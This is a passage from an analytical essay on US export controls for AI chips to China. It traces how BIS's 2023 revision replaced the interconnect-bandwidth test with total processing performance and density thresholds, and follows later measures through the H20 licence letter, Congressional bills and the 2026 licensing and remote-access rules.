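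Later decisions can help show what officials wanted in 2022, especially the decisions of October 2023, when the same leaders still ran BIS. These decisions are weaker evidence than a statement from 2022 would be, because officials had since learned more and sometimes had new aims.

### The October 2023 revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2023 that it had learned of chips the rule did not cover that could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did. The bureau did not name them, but the A800 and H800 fit the description. It said its review drew on public reporting, comments on the rule and information from the intelligence community, but it published no measurements.

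The new version of 3A090 uses two quantities. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is essentially the old compute score, but BIS now clearly takes the bit length from the numbers being multiplied, not from the running total. This settles the earlier doubt about 16-bit multiplication with 32-bit totals. The second, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only area made with modern, non-planar transistors counts, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding a large piece of older circuitry.

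A chip falls into the stricter tier, 3A090.a, if

TPP ≥ 4800, **or** TPP ≥ 1600 and density ≥ 5.92.

A second tier, 3A090.b, covers less powerful chips:

2400 ≤ TPP < 4800 and 1.6 ≤ density < 5.92, **or** TPP ≥ 1600 and 3.2 ≤ density < 5.92.

Neither tier has a condition on links. The table compares the two versions of the rule for five chips. Link speeds include PCIe.

| Chip | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | TPP | Density | 2022 version | 2023 version |
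|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | 464 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| Nvidia H800 | 528 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Not covered | Covered |
| Nvidia L40S | 64 | 5,864 | 9.6 | Not covered | Covered |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 64 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Not covered | Covered, but eligible for an exception |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,028 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

BIS could have caught the A800 and H800 by lowering the interconnect threshold from 600 to 400. It removed the threshold instead, which also extended the controls to the L40S, a data-centre card that communicates only through PCIe. If officials had still thought that slow links made a fast data-centre chip fairly harmless, they would have had a reason to leave that card out.

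### What replaced the interconnect threshold

Without the bandwidth condition, BIS had to spare gaming chips explicitly. It exempted slower chips not meant for data centres and created a notification procedure for faster ones. Exporters notify BIS before the first shipment to China, and officials have 25 days to review the sale. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year under this procedure, which also covers lower-tier data-centre chips.

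BIS wrote that the exemption was meant to stop the wider thresholds from covering more and more chips made for other uses as technology improved. The Semiconductor Industry Association had raised a similar concern about laptops and phones. BIS's explanation shows that officials cared about the effect on consumer products in 2023, once they had removed the bandwidth condition that limited it.

BIS added performance density to stop buyers from combining many smaller data-centre chips to match a restricted one. Suppose a manufacturer cut the A100's design in half. Each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4800. But because its area would also halve, to 413 square millimetres, its density would stay at 6.04 and it would still fall into the stricter tier. To avoid both tiers at the same speed, the half-size chip would need an area of more than 1,560 square millimetres, nearly twice what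 standard chipmaking equipment can print as one piece.

The density test has a minimum TPP. A chip with a quarter of an A100's computing speed would have a TPP of 1,248 and be exempt at any density, but a buyer would have to connect four of them to match one A100.

Density therefore addresses the concern about combined chips that Chhabra expressed in 2022, but on a different assumption. The 2023 rule treats small chips as a possible substitute for large ones regardless of their links, while the 2022 rule exempted fast chips with slow links. The two measures also close different gaps, since the interconnect threshold never stopped anyone from buying a larger number of chips below the compute threshold.

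BIS also wanted to simplify the entry after the complaints about unclear calculations. It told the commenter who had asked for a definition of "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090". This is wrong, because the new 3A090 printed in the same document contains no transfer rate, and BIS's summary of the changes describes removing the paragraph that had contained it.

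The parameter remained only in the lower-tier entry, 3A991.p, where a chip can still qualify with 150 gigabytes per second of traffic to chips other than volatile memory. The reply may have been left over from a draft that kept the condition, or its writer may have confused the two entries. If such a draft existed, BIS decided late in the process to drop the interconnect threshold.

### A proposed limit on traffic between groups of chips

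The same document contains good evidence that BIS had not given up on the idea behind the threshold. BIS asked the public for technical ways to prevent controlled chips from working together in large numbers, and suggested that it could then exempt those chips from 3A090.

In BIS's example, a product would contain a group of up to 256 AI chips joined by fast links. Its communication with anything outside would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device might use a cryptographic signature to prove to the others that it belonged to the group, with the secret key stored in tamper-proof hardware. BIS wrote that this could prevent training of the large models it was concerned about while still allowing training "at a small or medium scale".

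A limit of 1 gigabyte per second would be severe. The gradients for a GPT-3-sized model take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits, so two groups of chips sharing the work would need nearly six minutes to exchange them. At the speeds Narayanan and colleagues measured, 512 A100s would finish the arithmetic for one of their training steps in about 42 seconds. The chips would be idle most of the time unless the developer found a way to exchange much less data.

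The 2022 threshold had allowed each uncontrolled chip to transfer almost 300 gigabytes per second in each direction. It mostly measured links inside a server, while the 2023 proposal would have limited traffic out of a whole group of chips, much as Scher and Thiergart later suggested for international agreements. BIS evidently still believed that poor connections could make fast chips safe to sell, but it was now considering a far lower limit and wanted designs that would be "difficult to circumvent".

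### The H20 letter

After the 2023 revision, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the lower tier's threshold of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 that would otherwise have applied. Nvidia had avoided the 2022 controls with fast chips that had slower links. This time it reduced computing speed and kept the H100's full NVLink speed, because the new rule no longer gave it a reason to slow the links.

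On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to the company's filing. The government said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later, it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely.

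Under the 2022 rule, a chip that calculated quickly could be exempt if its links were slow. By 2025, link speed had returned to American export controls, but now fast links could make a chip subject to them even if it calculated slowly.

Intel received similar restrictions. It told Chinese customers that a chip would need a licence if it met any one of three thresholds, according to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025):

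- 1,400 gigabytes per second to and from its working memory
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of other input and output
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two combined

The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* reported that the H20 exceeds these limits by a wide margin. It does so because of its memory bandwidth, which is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the first limit. Its links carry 1,028 gigabytes per second including PCIe, slightly less than the second limit of 1,100. If officials had tested only interconnect bandwidth at that level, they would have missed the chip that prompted the restriction.

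The drafters of the 2022 rule had deliberately left out memory traffic. A chip generating text repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits how quickly it can run a large model. The new thresholds are therefore consistent with a concern about running models as well as training them, and they apply whether or not the chip is in a large cluster.

The government's stated reason still connects fast links with supercomputers more directly than anything BIS published about 3A090 in 2022. It supports the view that fast links make a chip more worrying, but it does not show that officials regarded slow links as a safeguard, which the joint test required.

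Some outside analysts had been urging a restriction on similar grounds. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Tencent had very likely breached the supercomputer control by installing H20s in a training facility, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The institute said the machine DeepSeek used to train V3 was probably in breach too.

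The claim about DeepSeek depends on which 32-bit formats officials count. At the H800's ordinary 32-bit peak of 67 trillion operations per second, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would reach about 137 petaflops, below the limit of 200. They would far exceed it if officials also counted a faster Nvidia format that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them less precisely. The government did not say that either company had broken the rules, but its concern about supercomputers suggests that it doubted whether the existing control on building them was enough.

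The restriction did not last in its original form. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the administration signalled it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China. Because the reasons were diplomatic, this is weak evidence of whether officials had changed their minds about the chip's links to other chips.

### Link speed in bills before Congress

In the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bipartisan group of senators proposed giving American customers the first chance to buy advanced chips before companies could export them to China and other countries of concern. The bill's definition of an advanced chip combines the 2023 limits on TPP and density with the three bandwidth limits that Intel had described to its customers, and a chip would qualify by meeting any of these tests.

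The sponsors' figures match Intel's to the last digit, which suggests that the sponsors copied them from the government's letters or got them from the same officials. The match is therefore not independent support for those numbers. A House version from October 2025, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), used the same TPP and density limits and added a memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second.

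The Senate sponsors had to exclude chips not designed or marketed for data centres, because a test of memory bandwidth can easily catch a gaming card. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has a memory bandwidth of about 1,790 gigabytes per second. Tom's Hardware reported that a separate bill, the SAFE CHIPS Act, also listed interconnect bandwidth as one of several alternative tests and excluded consumer products.

Each of these proposals would cover a fast data-centre chip even if it had no fast chip-to-chip links, so none of them revived the joint test of speed and bandwidth.

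### The 2026 rules and the present law

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on some chip sales to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the threshold to fit a particular product, as it did with the A100 in 2022.

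This rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, but an exporter must report it, and an independent American laboratory must check the figure before shipment. Officials can therefore consider bandwidth when they decide on an application.

BIS defined interconnect bandwidth in almost the same words as in 2022, as the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" over all of a chip's inputs and outputs. It added that the total includes connections over a "system peripheral bus", which would cover PCIe and settle a point the 2022 text left unclear. BIS also required traffic to memory reached through an interconnect to count as either memory or interconnect bandwidth, so a designer cannot exclude it from the count by moving memory off the chip's package.

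The exporter must meet several other conditions, including that the total computing power of a product shipped to China is no more than half of what the company has shipped to American customers, and that the buyer is not a military user. Most of the conditions concern supply, buyers and remote access, which were not part of BIS's 2022 chip test.

BIS has since gone further towards measuring the computing power that Chinese companies can use, wherever the chips are. Its May 2026 guidance reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China still needed licences for advanced chips outside the country, unless another part of the regulations allowed an exception (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad. BIS said it wanted to stop them from getting around the chip controls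 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new control applies when an exporter knows that a data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s. The chips DeepSeek used to train V3 total about 32 million TPP. BIS also counts data centres together if their operators have networked them to share work as a unified whole, but the test, as the law firm describes it, does not include a minimum network speed.

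This limit applies directly to the size of a computation, which the interconnect threshold could restrict only indirectly. BIS could not simply have used it in 2022 for chips going to China, because a chip exporter, unlike a data centre that rents out computing power, may not know how much computing each customer will do.

As of December 2026, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4800 or more needs a licence for China whatever the speed of its links. Slower chips may also need one because of their density or a letter to a particular company. A slow link no longer exempts a fast chip from 3A090, though exporters still report link speed under the January policy and it remains an alternative test in the lower-tier entry.

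### A mistaken premise or a poorly chosen number

One interpretation is that BIS was wrong in 2022 to think that slow links made fast chips much less useful. The finding of "nearly comparable" capability and the decision to cover even the L40S both support this interpretation. If BIS had still relied on that premise for ordinary sales, it could have lowered the interconnect threshold instead of removing it.

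Another possibility is that the premise was reasonable but the threshold of 600 gigabytes per second was too high, since cutting a chip's link speed to 400 would slow training only slightly. BIS's finding makes sense for chips with links of 400, but it does not show that chips with only PCIe are nearly as good for training the largest models. Chipmakers might also have responded to a lower threshold with another redesign, so officials could have dropped the bandwidth test as unworkable without deciding that link speed was unimportant.

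The second interpretation fits the evidence better. It explains why BIS could remove the interconnect threshold and, in the same document, consider exempting chips with a strict limit on outside communication. It also fits the measurements, which show that moving from PCIe to NVLink matters much more than moving from 400 to 600 GB/s. But BIS did give up one part of its earlier position, that moderately slower links were a good enough reason to leave a fast chip uncontrolled.

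It would be unfair to judge the 2022 drafters by how well DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s two years later, because they could not have predicted that. But they could have foreseen that manufacturers would slow the links between chips. The rule's phrase "programmable to have" suggests that they had considered reduced links and were prepared to accept chips whose links were permanently below 600 GB/s.

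The decisions of 2025 and 2026 are less useful for understanding the 2022 officials' reasoning, because a different administration made them and weighed trade and security differently. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS considers allowing sales of the H200 to China, although the chip has more than three times the computing speed and 1.7 times the link speed at which the 2022 rule restricted chips. That policy is not evidence that officials in 2022 were unconcerned about either speed.
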